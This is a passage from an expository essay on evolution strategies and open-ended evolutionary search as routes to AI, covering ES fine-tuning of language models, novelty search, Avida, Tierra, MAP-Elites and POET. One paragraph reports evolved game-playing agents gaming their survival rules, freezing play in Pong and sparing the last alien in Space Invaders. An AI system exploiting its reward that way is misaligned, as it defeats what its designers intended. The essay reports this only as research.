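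1/√(1 + *d*/*N*)

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) derives the same signal and noise. The formula also agrees with an exact result in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026), where the variance of the estimate is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the slope.

For a network with a billion parameters, this gives:

| Trials per step | Cosine with the true slope | Progress compared with an exact gradient step |
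|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0002 | 0.00000003 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 100 billion | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The last column assumes that the fitness function curves downwards equally in every direction. In that case, the best step in the estimated direction achieves only a fraction *N*/(*N* + *d*), the square of the cosine, of the gain from the best step along the true slope. On a perfectly straight slope, the search could make up for a low cosine by taking a longer step, because sideways movement wouldn't change the score. Real fitness functions curve, so moving too far sideways lowers the score.

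When the number of trials per generation, *N*, is much smaller than the number of parameters, *d*, each trial makes about 1/*d* as much progress as an exact gradient step, however the trials are grouped into generations. A search over a billion parameters would need about a billion trials to match one gradient step, which takes as much compute as three trials.

### How many bits selection can store

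A similar limit applies to genes. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post, argues that if half of all offspring die before breeding, the gene pool can gain at most one bit of information per generation, even with sexual reproduction. At one generation a year, the gene pool could have gained at most 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, in the roughly 600 million years since the first animals.

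The physicist David MacKay got a different answer for sexual reproduction in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome has *G* genes, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives.

Without recombination, all new variation comes from mutation. Once three quarters of the genes are good, three quarters of mutations do harm. A higher mutation rate creates more differences for selection to act on but also does more damage, and even at the best rate the average genome gains only about half a good gene per generation. With recombination, children receive random mixtures of their parents' genes. The children differ from one another by roughly √*G* good genes, and each is equally likely to be better or worse than the parents' average. Selection can therefore add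 a fraction of √*G* good genes each generation.

In MacKay's model, a genome of 10,000 genes, half of them good at the start, takes about 10,000 generations to reach perfection without recombination and about 250 with it. With recombination, the population therefore gains about 40 bits per generation, so the one-bit limit does not hold for recombining populations in this model. Recombination helps for the same reason that averaging helps an evolution strategy. Each survival is weak evidence about every gene at once, and that evidence adds up across a large population. But the result assumes that each gene helps or harms independently. Where genes are useful only in particular combinations, recombination also breaks up good combinations, and its advantage may shrink or disappear.

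### What selection cannot find

These limits concern speed. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which tasks evolution could master at all in a reasonable time. In *Evolvability* (2009), he supposed that each situation an organism may meet is described by *n* yes-or-no facts and has one best response. An organism's performance is how often it gives that response across situations. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, and a limited number of experiences provides an estimate of each mutant's performance. A mutant that performs noticeably better replaces the current organism. If there is none, one that performs about as well replaces it.

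Valiant called a class of tasks evolvable if this process reaches nearly perfect performance on every task in the class, from any starting point. The resources it needs must also grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, which rules out growth like 2ⁿ.

Vitaly Feldman showed in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that something is evolvable under this definition exactly when a restricted kind of learner can learn it efficiently. The learner can only propose rules and find out roughly how well each rule's answers correlate, on average, with the correct ones. It never sees an individual example with its correct answer.

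Parity functions are an example of what the restriction rules out. Suppose there are 50 switches, and the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of the switches in a secret set are on. If the secret set is switches 1 and 2 and an organism uses switches 1, 2 and 3, it is right only when switch 3 is off, which is half the time. Every other wrong set is also right half the time. An organism that is one switch away from the answer therefore scores no better than one that is completely wrong, so selection can't favor closer guesses and would have to find the right set by chance among about 10¹⁵. A learner who could see individual cases would need only a few more than 50 of them, because each case gives an equation, and solving the equations with simple algebra identifies the set.

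Parity is a weak argument for gradient descent, though. In practice gradient descent averages slopes over many examples, and for parity functions those averages are almost the same whichever set is the secret one, so it usually fails too. Valiant's definition also counts any fixed power of *n* as feasible, so it doesn't reflect the factor of *d* that makes evolution strategies need so much computation. And we have no proof that intelligence requires anything like a parity function. The theory identifies tasks that a search using only average scores can't learn, but the case for gradient descent depends mostly on how much computation each step takes.

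### Competing with reinforcement learning

Evolution strategies have nevertheless done well on tasks where no exact gradient is available. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. After an hour of training on 720 processor cores, their networks did better than a standard reinforcement learning method on 23 Atari games and worse on 28. They needed three to ten times as much play to reach similar results, but saved computation by skipping backpropagation.

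Reinforcement learning also starts from a score. The network tries actions and receives a reward, and backpropagation makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Because the reward often comes only at the end, it is hard to determine which of a thousand moves won the game, and the gradient estimate is noisy. An evolution strategy puts the randomness in the parameters instead of the actions, so a longer game does not add noise in the same way. It also runs easily on many machines. If they all use the same random number generator, each can reconstruct the others' perturbations, so they need to exchange only scores.

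The networks in such experiments had at most a few million parameters, and most researchers assumed that the method could not cope with billions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it on language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. This further training is called fine-tuning. The main task was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each step used only 30 perturbed copies of the model. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with two widely used reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO:

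| Model and number of parameters | Accuracy before (%) | Best reinforcement learning result (%) | Evolution strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model, whereas each reinforcement learning run had its settings tuned separately. By the formula above, 30 trials on seven billion parameters should give a cosine of less than 0.0001, so it is surprising that the method worked at all.

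*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs (2026)* criticises the study for relying mostly on one dataset and for not analysing what the models lost during continued training. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, examined both points with a four-billion-parameter model and four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 steps, the evolution strategy was ahead of GRPO on three tasks but well behind on chemistry. After 300 steps, it was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

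Hoy and colleagues also trained a model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 steps on each. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and lost 1.3 with GRPO. When they used 300 steps per task, performance on the earlier tasks dropped sharply. So the original result holds up on other tasks, but longer training tends to damage abilities that the fitness function does not measure.

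One advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO is that they can score a model's behaviour as a whole. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. They rewarded both correct answers and accurate judgments about them. In one three-billion-parameter model, a standard measure of how well the judgments separated right from wrong answers rose from 0.29 to 1.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. The researchers chose an evolution strategy because backpropagation cannot carry a gradient from one conversation to another. Reinforcement learning can in principle get round this by treating the two conversations as one episode, so the advantage is mainly convenience.

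Fine-tuning can also keep a model's answers varied. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning (2026)* reports broader coverage of reasoning problems than with GRPO. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) scored models on a set of four attempts at each problem instead of a single attempt. The number of different answers in each set rose during training but fell when they scored single attempts, so the variety came from what they chose to score, at least in that experiment.

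### Why thirty trials can be enough

The estimate of a billion trials per gradient step assumed that the fitness function curves equally in every direction. If it instead curves in only *r* directions and is flat in all the others, random movement in the flat directions doesn't lower fitness, and a step using *N* trials makes *N*/(*N* + *r*) as much progress as an exact gradient step. If *r* is 30, then 30 trials give half the progress, even with seven billion parameters. The cosine is still tiny, but it no longer matters much. Roughly, *r* is the effective number of dimensions.

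Measurements of how far the models' weights moved support this explanation. After the first task in the sequence, the evolution strategy had moved the weights of Hoy and colleagues' model a distance of 87, compared with 1 for GRPO, for about the same accuracy. Almost all of the 87 was random drift. A random walk should cover a distance of α√(*Td*/*N*), which comes to about 87 for a step size α of 0.00075, *T* = 100 steps, *d* = four billion parameters and *N* = 30 trials per step. Models made by averaging the weights from the two methods also did about as well as either, so the drift had hardly affected performance on the tasks. It may have contributed to the loss of general knowledge, however, since weight changes that don't affect one task can still affect the model's other abilities.

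Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. Early on, many of the 30 perturbed copies did better than their parent. Later, every copy did worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving.

Perturbations of that size damage every copy by a similar amount, so subtracting the average score removes this shared loss. The remaining differences show which perturbations contained slightly more of the useful direction. Averaging 30 of them preserves the useful part and makes the irrelevant part about five times smaller, which avoids most of the damage. By their estimate, the model still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. Using more than about 30 copies brought little further gain per step.

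Rechenberg's original method, which kept the better of one parent and one offspring, would have stopped improving at that point unless it made its perturbations smaller. A rule that moved toward the best of the 30 copies, with the move scaled down to the usual step size, made progress, but less than the weighted average did. The successful method is therefore closer to a crude form of gradient descent than to survival of the fittest, and its success is weak evidence for methods that depend on finding a fitter individual in each generation.

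The flat directions and nearby improvements seem to come largely from the earlier training. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to trained language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and measured how often this improved performance on a task. Larger models improved more often. They then tried almost pure guessing, in which they made 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the best 50 and chose each answer by a vote among the outputs. With the same training computation, this roughly matched PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy, but answering a question took 50 times as much computation. Some of the gains came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

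The same guessing fails with an untrained model. Gan and Isola showed this with a small network that continues curves. Before training, 1,000 random perturbations hardly changed the shape of its predictions. After training on several kinds of curve, some perturbations made it continue a straight line well. On this account, fine-tuning mostly selects abilities that gradient descent has already made easy to find. So the success of evolution strategies at fine-tuning is good evidence that they can adapt a capable network but weak evidence that they can create one.

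An untrained network can have few effective dimensions too, if the task is easy. Dailey and colleagues also trained a 60,000-parameter network to recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights, with only 16 trials per step. *Hyper-ES (2026)*, by contrast, calls direct search over all the parameters of a language model "ineffective and unstable", because random directions are nearly at right angles to the useful ones, and proposes searching a small subspace instead. It is right about the geometry, but the fine-tuning results show that direct search can still work. Searching a subspace deliberately reduces *d*, which should help most on tasks with many effective dimensions.

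### Training a language model from nothing

An evolution strategy probably needs many more trials per step to train a network from scratch, and until recently large populations were impractical. Each candidate needs its own random change to every weight, and moving those numbers takes a computer longer than doing the arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues solved most of this problem with a method called EGGROLL. It draws one random number for each row and one for each column of a table of weights, then multiplies them to get the change to each weight. For a table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, this replaces 67 million random numbers with about 16,000. Candidates then run at up to 91 percent of the speed of an ordinary model.

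The shortcut reduces accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that it increases the variance of the slope estimate by only 0.098 percent for a table 4,096 entries wide. They also construct a fitness function on which EGGROLL moves away from a peak instead of towards it, but they prove that this cannot happen if the function is quadratic. Most smooth functions are nearly quadratic close to a peak. Their improved version compares each candidate with the rest of the population instead of with a mirror image of itself, so each direction takes one trial instead of two. Given the same training time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning tests and significantly worse in none.

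Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from random weights. All its weights were whole numbers between −127 and 127, and its only nonlinearity came from clipping results to that range. Ordinary gradient descent does not work directly on such a network, because the score has no slope when weights change in whole steps, but an evolution strategy can still compare scores. The network learned to predict text one character at a time, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576.

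At the largest population, its error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte, meaning that it needed on average 3.40 further bits of information to identify each character. A transformer, the usual design for language models, reached 3.58 when trained by gradient descent. Lower is better, so the evolved model won, but the comparison was equal only in some respects:

| | Evolution strategy | Gradient descent |
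|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MiniPile | MiniPile |
| Text per step | 16 sequences | 16 sequences |
| Layers and width | 6 layers, 256 wide | 6 layers, 256 wide |
| Design | Recurrent network | Transformer |
| Numbers | 8-bit integers | 32-bit decimals |
| Total computation | About 180 times as many GPU-hours | 1 |

The last row matters most because, with 180 times the computation, a researcher using gradient descent could have trained a much larger transformer or gone through the same text many more times. Sarkar and colleagues present the result as a way to turn extra computation into better predictions when data is limited, and it does show that. It doesn't show that an evolution strategy would outperform gradient descent with equal computation. Because the two networks had different designs, it can't show how much of the difference came from the training method.

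Both models were also very weak. In 1951 Claude Shannon calculated that someone who knows only the previous letter of an English text needs about 3.3 more bits to identify the next one. His alphabet had no capitals or punctuation, so his figure isn't strictly comparable, but it suggests that neither model had learned much more than which characters tend to follow which.

The formula for the cosine shows why this would be hard to scale up. The network had about 4.9 million parameters, and the largest population consisted of 524,288 perturbations and their mirror images. On a linear function, a mirror image adds no information about the direction, so the cosine was at most about 0.3, which is thousands of times higher than in the fine-tuning experiments. A model with seven billion parameters would need about 1.5 billion trials per step to keep the same ratio of trials to parameters.

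Training from scratch might not need the same ratio at that size, since larger networks may have proportionally fewer effective dimensions. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a few dozen trials would be enough. With a population of two, the network learned far less from the same data, and Sarkar and colleagues concluded that large populations are critical for this kind of training.

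Evolutionary and gradient-based methods are more evenly matched in fine-tuning. On Countdown, a recurrent model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35 percent accuracy with EGGROLL and 23 percent with GRPO, on the same hardware and in the same time. The recurrent design suits EGGROLL because it leaves memory free for testing many candidates at once. With a four-billion-parameter transformer, both methods averaged 41.4 percent across five mathematics tests, although EGGROLL was well ahead on one and well behind on another.

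## Choosing what to select for

A project to evolve a mind from scratch has to decide what makes one candidate better than another, because general intelligence has no ready-made score like those in Countdown puzzles and Atari games. More computing power lets the project test more candidates, but if the fitness function gives high scores to the wrong ones, a bigger search only finds more of them.

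### IQ tests for bacteria

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman imagine someone trying to evolve human intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests and breeding from the best performers. Clune (2019) explains in *AI-GAs* that the test gives no guidance until the population contains something about as clever as a child. Every bacterium scores zero, so fitness does not covary with any trait and the selection term of the Price equation is zero. A larger population would not help, because the additional bacteria would also score zero.

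An easier test would help, but nobody knows which one to use. The project could reward bacteria for moving towards food, then reward their descendants for remembering where the food was, and so on. This requires knowing which abilities lead to intelligence, and the useful early steps may look nothing like the goal. Clune gives the example of the microwave oven, which came out of radar technology. A company that paid its engineers to heat food a little faster each year would probably have developed better stoves rather than a microwave. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that scores become less useful as a guide to reaching a goal as the goal becomes more ambitious.

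### Dead ends in a maze

A deceptive fitness function is worse than one that returns only zeros. Zeros don't push the search in any direction, but a deceptive score rises along paths that lead away from the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer escapes by pushing their fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards.

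They tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. The fitness function gave higher scores to robots that finished closer to the goal, measured in a straight line. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the harder one a robot had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal.

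Lehman and Stanley then ran the same search with a score that ignored the goal. Their method, novelty search, rewards a robot for finishing where others have not. The score is the average squared distance from the robot's final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, including those in an archive of earlier ones. If the search uses the three nearest positions, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from them scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that finishes 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122, even if it is further from the goal.

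| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for approaching the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar pattern in other mazes. In the most deceptive one, the goal-based search failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48 and a variant that rewards departures from predicted behaviour succeeded in 67.

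Removing two walls from the maze almost eliminated novelty search's advantage. Robots could then reach new places by wandering across empty ground, which did not make them better at getting through a maze. Novelty search works well when the environment allows few kinds of new behaviour, so that once the easy ones run out, only more skilful behaviour counts as novel.

Novelty search also requires someone to decide what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their final positions in a maze, and solving a maze means reaching a certain position. When they divided the maze into just 16 squares and ignored differences within a square, the search still succeeded, though it needed about three times as many trials. But when they compared robots by their distance from the goal, which treats robots on opposite sides of the goal as alike if they are equally far from it, only 11 of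 40 runs succeeded. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a final position would be for a mind, and two programs can differ in endless ways that have nothing to do with intelligence.

### A ladder of rewards in Avida

Another way to avoid dead ends is to reward intermediate steps. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) measured the effect of such rewards in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for space and processing time. Each population began as 3,600 copies of a program that could only reproduce.

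Programs could earn extra processing time, and so reproduce faster, by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic operation in the programs' instruction set was NAND ("not and"), and EQU requires at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. The rewards rose with difficulty. The two easiest functions each doubled a program's rate of processing, while EQU multiplied it by 32. Lenski and colleagues then withheld some of the rewards:

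| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, an average of about 21 million each, versus 12 million when all nine functions earned a reward. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write has 19 instructions. With 26 instructions to choose from, there are about 8 × 10²⁶ sequences of that length. Many other programs also perform EQU, but a search without intermediate rewards still had little chance of finding one.

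Fitness rose unevenly in the successful populations. In one that the researchers traced step by step, a mutation destroyed the ability to perform the simple NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. The next mutation in that line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on that mutation. A search that threw out every candidate less fit than its parent would have discarded this line before it produced EQU.

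The experiment supports Moravec's idea that evolution can handle complexity by building in useful stages. Some readers might object that rewarding the stages made the result too easy to achieve. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate forms. This is a good defense of the theory, but it doesn't help an engineer, who has to supply the stages. The researchers could rank the functions because they already knew how many NANDs each one needed, and no one has a comparable list for intelligence. However, the middle row of the table suggests that a list with a few gaps might be good enough.

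### Worlds that run out of ideas

The biologist Thomas Ray argues in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* against preset fitness functions, because organisms left to compete will find ways to exploit one another that no designer would have thought of. Tierra, Ray's digital world, started with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing but copy itself.

Parasites soon evolved that used other programs to reproduce. Some programs then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites used the parasites for their own reproduction and drove them extinct. The survivors evolved into communities whose members could reproduce only in groups, and cheats then invaded those communities. The programs also became up to 5.75 times as efficient at copying themselves within a few hours.

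Ray acknowledged that this fell "far short of the Cambrian explosion", the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. According to Lehman and Stanley, Tierra and similar worlds all eventually struggle to produce anything new. PolyWorld, whose creatures moved around a two-dimensional landscape, produced flocking and foraging before innovation appeared to slow. Another world, Geb, passed a formal test for unlimited evolution but did not approach nature's diversity or complexity. Researchers commonly conclude that the worlds need to be more lifelike, a change that would add to the computation missing from the published estimates.

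Competition can add selection pressure where a fixed set of rewards would not. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes an experiment that added parasites to Avida. A parasite could infect a host only by performing a logic function that the host used to collect resources, so hosts benefited from evolving functions that the parasites lacked. Complex traits emerged from this competition, but the researchers had still chosen the nine functions that hosts and parasites competed over.

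A designer who removes the fitness function still influences evolution by deciding what kills an organism. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, turned video games into tests of survival. In their version of Pong, an organism died when it conceded a point. The population evolved to hold the paddle in one spot from which the computer opponent returned the ball to the same place forever. In Space Invaders, where the game ends once the player has shot every alien, the organisms left the last alien alive and dodged its fire. These solutions are creative, as Schmidgall and Hays say, but they also show that a rule about death can reward unintended behaviour, just as a score can.

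### Keeping the best of every kind

In nature, cheetahs compete with other cheetahs and not with trees, so a forest can contain many good designs at once. Quality-diversity search imitates this by comparing candidates only with others of the same kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced the best-known version, MAP-Elites:

1. Choose some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divide the possible combinations into the cells of a grid.
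2. Create some random candidates. Measure each one's features and its performance, such as its walking speed, and place it in the matching cell.
3. Pick a candidate from the grid, make a slightly altered copy, and measure the copy.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a slower robot, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 3.

The search ends with the fastest tall, thin robot, the fastest short, heavy robot, and so on. A copy may belong in a different cell from its parent and replace the best design there, which Clune considers essential to the method's success. A design stuck at a local optimum in one cell can then be replaced by one that developed elsewhere, much as radar technology led to the microwave oven. Such a map also helps when conditions change. Clune and colleagues used one to let a damaged robot find a new way of walking within one or two minutes.

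*Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) points out that MAP-Elites needs a great many fitness evaluations. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells but ten features give ten billion. The user also has to choose the features, so the method works best when someone already knows which differences matter.

Explicitly preserving diversity may not be necessary. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) kept a goal-based score in a deceptive maze but split it according to the part of the maze in which a robot earned it. Parents were chosen by lexicase selection, which takes the partial scores in random order and keeps only the best performers on each. A robot with a poor total could become a parent if it did best in one part of the maze. With 16 or 64 partial scores, this method did better than MAP-Elites. So part of the problem with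 goal-based scores comes from adding everything into one number too early. Splitting the score was simple here because a maze is easy to divide into regions, which may not be true of intelligence.

### POET and the evolving obstacle course

All these searches take place in a world that a person has designed in advance. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the world evolve along with its inhabitants. The inhabitants were simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a neural network, and their worlds were obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The method works like this:

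1. Start with flat ground and one walker, and train the walker with an evolution strategy.
2. When it walks well enough, copy its course and make a small change, such as a wider gap.
3. Try existing walkers on the new course. Discard the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them.
4. Give the course a copy of the walker that did best on it, and train that copy there. Training on the older courses continues in parallel.
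5. From time to time, try walkers from each course on the others. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
6. Keep making new courses from those whose walkers have succeeded.

Wang and colleagues compared POET with two simpler methods, using difficult courses that POET had invented and solved. Training a new walker directly on such a course failed, as did training it on a series of courses that became steadily more like the difficult one. POET depended on moving walkers between courses. It often replaced a walker that had stopped improving with one that had learned a different skill on another course, and nobody could have predicted which course the replacement would come from.

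The comparison favoured POET because it included only courses that POET could solve. Even so, the failure of the gradual series is good evidence that a sensible-looking curriculum can be deceptive.

POET is an example of open-ended search, which should keep producing new kinds of problems and solutions with no fixed final target. In practice, it could vary only the roughness of the ground and the size of the gaps and stumps, so it could never invent a different kind of problem, such as one involving a door or a chessboard. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original version had trouble "balancing creativity and optimization".

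### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Clune, who helped to develop POET, saw it as a first step in a larger programme. Most AI researchers, on Clune's account, follow a manual path. They invent the components of intelligence one by one, such as memory, attention and planning, and assume that somebody will eventually fit them together. There might be dozens or hundreds of components, each with many variants that interact in unpredictable ways, and combining them might take something like the Apollo programme. Clune proposed building an AI-generating algorithm instead, which would learn to produce general AI (AI at least as smart as people) by itself. It would rest on three "pillars":

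- **Architectures.** An outer loop searches for the wiring of neural networks.
- **Learning algorithms.** An outer loop also searches for the way in which a network learns during its own run.
- **Learning environments.** The system generates the problems that learners practise on, and presents them in a useful order.

Clune thought the pillar of learning environments was the hardest and the least studied. He also insisted that the programme was not an "evolutionary approach", because gradient descent could also run the outer loop. He rejected the label partly because many machine learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and might dismiss the idea because of the name.

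Clune believed that this path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, though with "high uncertainty", and he also thought it was more dangerous. He based this partly on the history of computer vision, where researchers spent years designing ways to detect edges and textures, then found from about 2012 that networks did better when they learned the whole task from data. He expected the same to happen to the design of AI. An AI-generating algorithm could also use almost any amount of computing power as it became cheaper, and small teams could start work at once. Finally, he argued that it was the only approach certain to work, because it had already worked on Earth. That argument depends on how much luck evolution needed and on whether a computer can run the essential parts of the process.

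### The prediction seven years later

The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from something much closer to the manual path. On each of the three pillars, people or human culture supplied most of what Clune hoped an algorithm would find:

| Pillar | Source in today's language models |
|---|---|
| Architectures | Mostly variants of the transformer, which people designed |
| Learning algorithms | Gradient descent, which people chose, though trained models can also learn from examples in a prompt |
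| Learning environments | Mainly text that people wrote, followed by practice tasks such as coding |

Clune's main reason for expecting the manual path to be slow looks wrong. Engineers took a fairly simple design and trained it on far more data, and many of the abilities on Clune's list developed during training. They did not have to invent and combine hundreds of separate components. This does not quite refute his prediction, because he expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term and to fall behind later.

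Clune wrote that if a few basic principles turned out to be enough, with everything else learned, the result would look more like his approach than the manual one. On that reading, language models partly confirm his view that learning beats design. They don't support the view that a system has to generate its own world, and a prediction that counted as correct whether a system succeeded with or without generating its own world would rule out very little.

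Language models also weaken the argument from deception. Predicting the next word is a fixed objective, but it gives a useful signal at every level of ability. Learning which letters are common improves a model's score, and learning grammar, facts and reasoning improves it further. An ambitious goal can therefore have an informative score. However, this score depends on a huge supply of text by people who are already intelligent, which a project that evolved minds from scratch would not have.

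### What counts as open-ended

Defenders of open-ended search answer that human text can improve AI only up to a point. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that high-quality text may soon run out and that a system that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks will have to create and test new knowledge. They define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of items and tries to predict the later ones.

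Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty.** For any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ that is harder to predict: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** Seeing more items always helps. If t′ is later than t but earlier than T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

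An error of T − t would satisfy both conditions. After three items, the error is 7 on the tenth item and 17 on the twentieth, so later items are harder. After eight items, the error on the tenth has fallen to 2, so the observer is learning.

A television showing random static fails the novelty requirement because, once the observer has learned the odds of each kind of dot, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the television keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static, it fails the learnability requirement, because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next. Whether something is open-ended can also depend on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which could never learn the principles behind them.

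By this definition, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, who could learn from its games but still met new strategies that beat them. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, was open-ended for about a month. After that, it produced less and less that was new because its tasks and its network were limited. Tierra had levelled off in the same way, with a much smaller set of challenges.

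The definition is useful because it separates novelty from noise, but being open-ended in this sense does not bring a system closer to general intelligence. AlphaGo could only play Go, and Clune notes that an algorithm could produce endless new music without producing a mind. AlphaGo also had a fixed objective, which was to win. If it counts as open-ended, the need for new knowledge is not by itself a reason to abandon objectives.

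Hughes and colleagues suggest combining open-ended search with large models trained on human data. These models have learned a good deal about what people find interesting, so they can be used both to generate variations and to choose which ones are worth pursuing. Earlier searches had no comparable way to choose. Agents that rewrite their own code already use language models to generate changes. This is a reasonable plan for going beyond human knowledge, but it belongs to the weak form of the proposal, because selection relies on a model that gradient descent has already trained on human writing.

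### Growing minds in an artificial ecology

Some researchers still want to do without such a judge. In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) proposes an artificial ecology in which simple computing units compete for a limited supply of energy and feed on data. Units that run out of energy dissolve, while the rest survive and vary at random. Zare predicts that specialised brain regions, curiosity and reasoning by analogy would emerge without anyone rewarding them. The proposal is theoretical. Zare's main argument for it is that a system with no reward function has no reward to exploit.

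Zare concedes that the equation governing energy is "a designed selection criterion", though one that measures whether a unit can sustain itself rather than whether it does what people want. Which units survive depends on what earns energy and what uses it up. When Pilgrim and colleagues penalized language-model agents for every token, the surviving agents wrote less and got most of their arithmetic wrong. An ecology in which thinking uses a lot of energy could likewise select for units that think as little as possible.

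The designer therefore has to build a suitable environment instead of a mind, which may be just as hard. Clune says he doesn't know what an environment generator should aim for. His most promising idea is to favour environments where learners can make progress and where experience from earlier environments gives them a head start. He bets that a few general principles like these will be easier to find than a complete curriculum for a mind. POET gives some support for this, since a simple rule that obstacle courses be neither too easy nor too hard was enough to produce a useful series of them.

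But POET's world was tiny, and Clune would like a generator that could produce any possible environment. He and his colleagues have experimented with neural networks that create training data for other networks. In one test, the artificial data taught a network to recognise handwritten digits four times as fast as real examples did, but that test had a known target. Clune acknowledges that without one, a generator able to produce anything may have too many possibilities to search. Novelty search had the same problem on a small scale once robots could leave the maze.

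Copying the natural world does not solve the problem. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) aims to evolve human-like intelligence by giving artificial creatures the same problems that animals face, but it says that matching the freedom of the natural environment in a simulation "is not feasible". It suggests starting with a simplified world, comparing the behaviour that evolves with that of real animals, and changing the world or the creatures where the two differ. This is a sensible way to do research, but every change requires another run of evolution, so researchers would be looking for a suitable world by trial and error, as Turing's experimenter looked for a suitable child machine.

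## Evolving learning algorithms and code, with language models proposing the changes

Choosing a fitness function is much easier when evolutionary search has to find only one part of an AI system. Researchers can score a learning rule by how well a network learns with it, and a program by whether it gives the right answer or how fast it runs. Most of the working results come from this weak form of the proposal, in which evolution searches for a single part.

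### Learning rules found by machine

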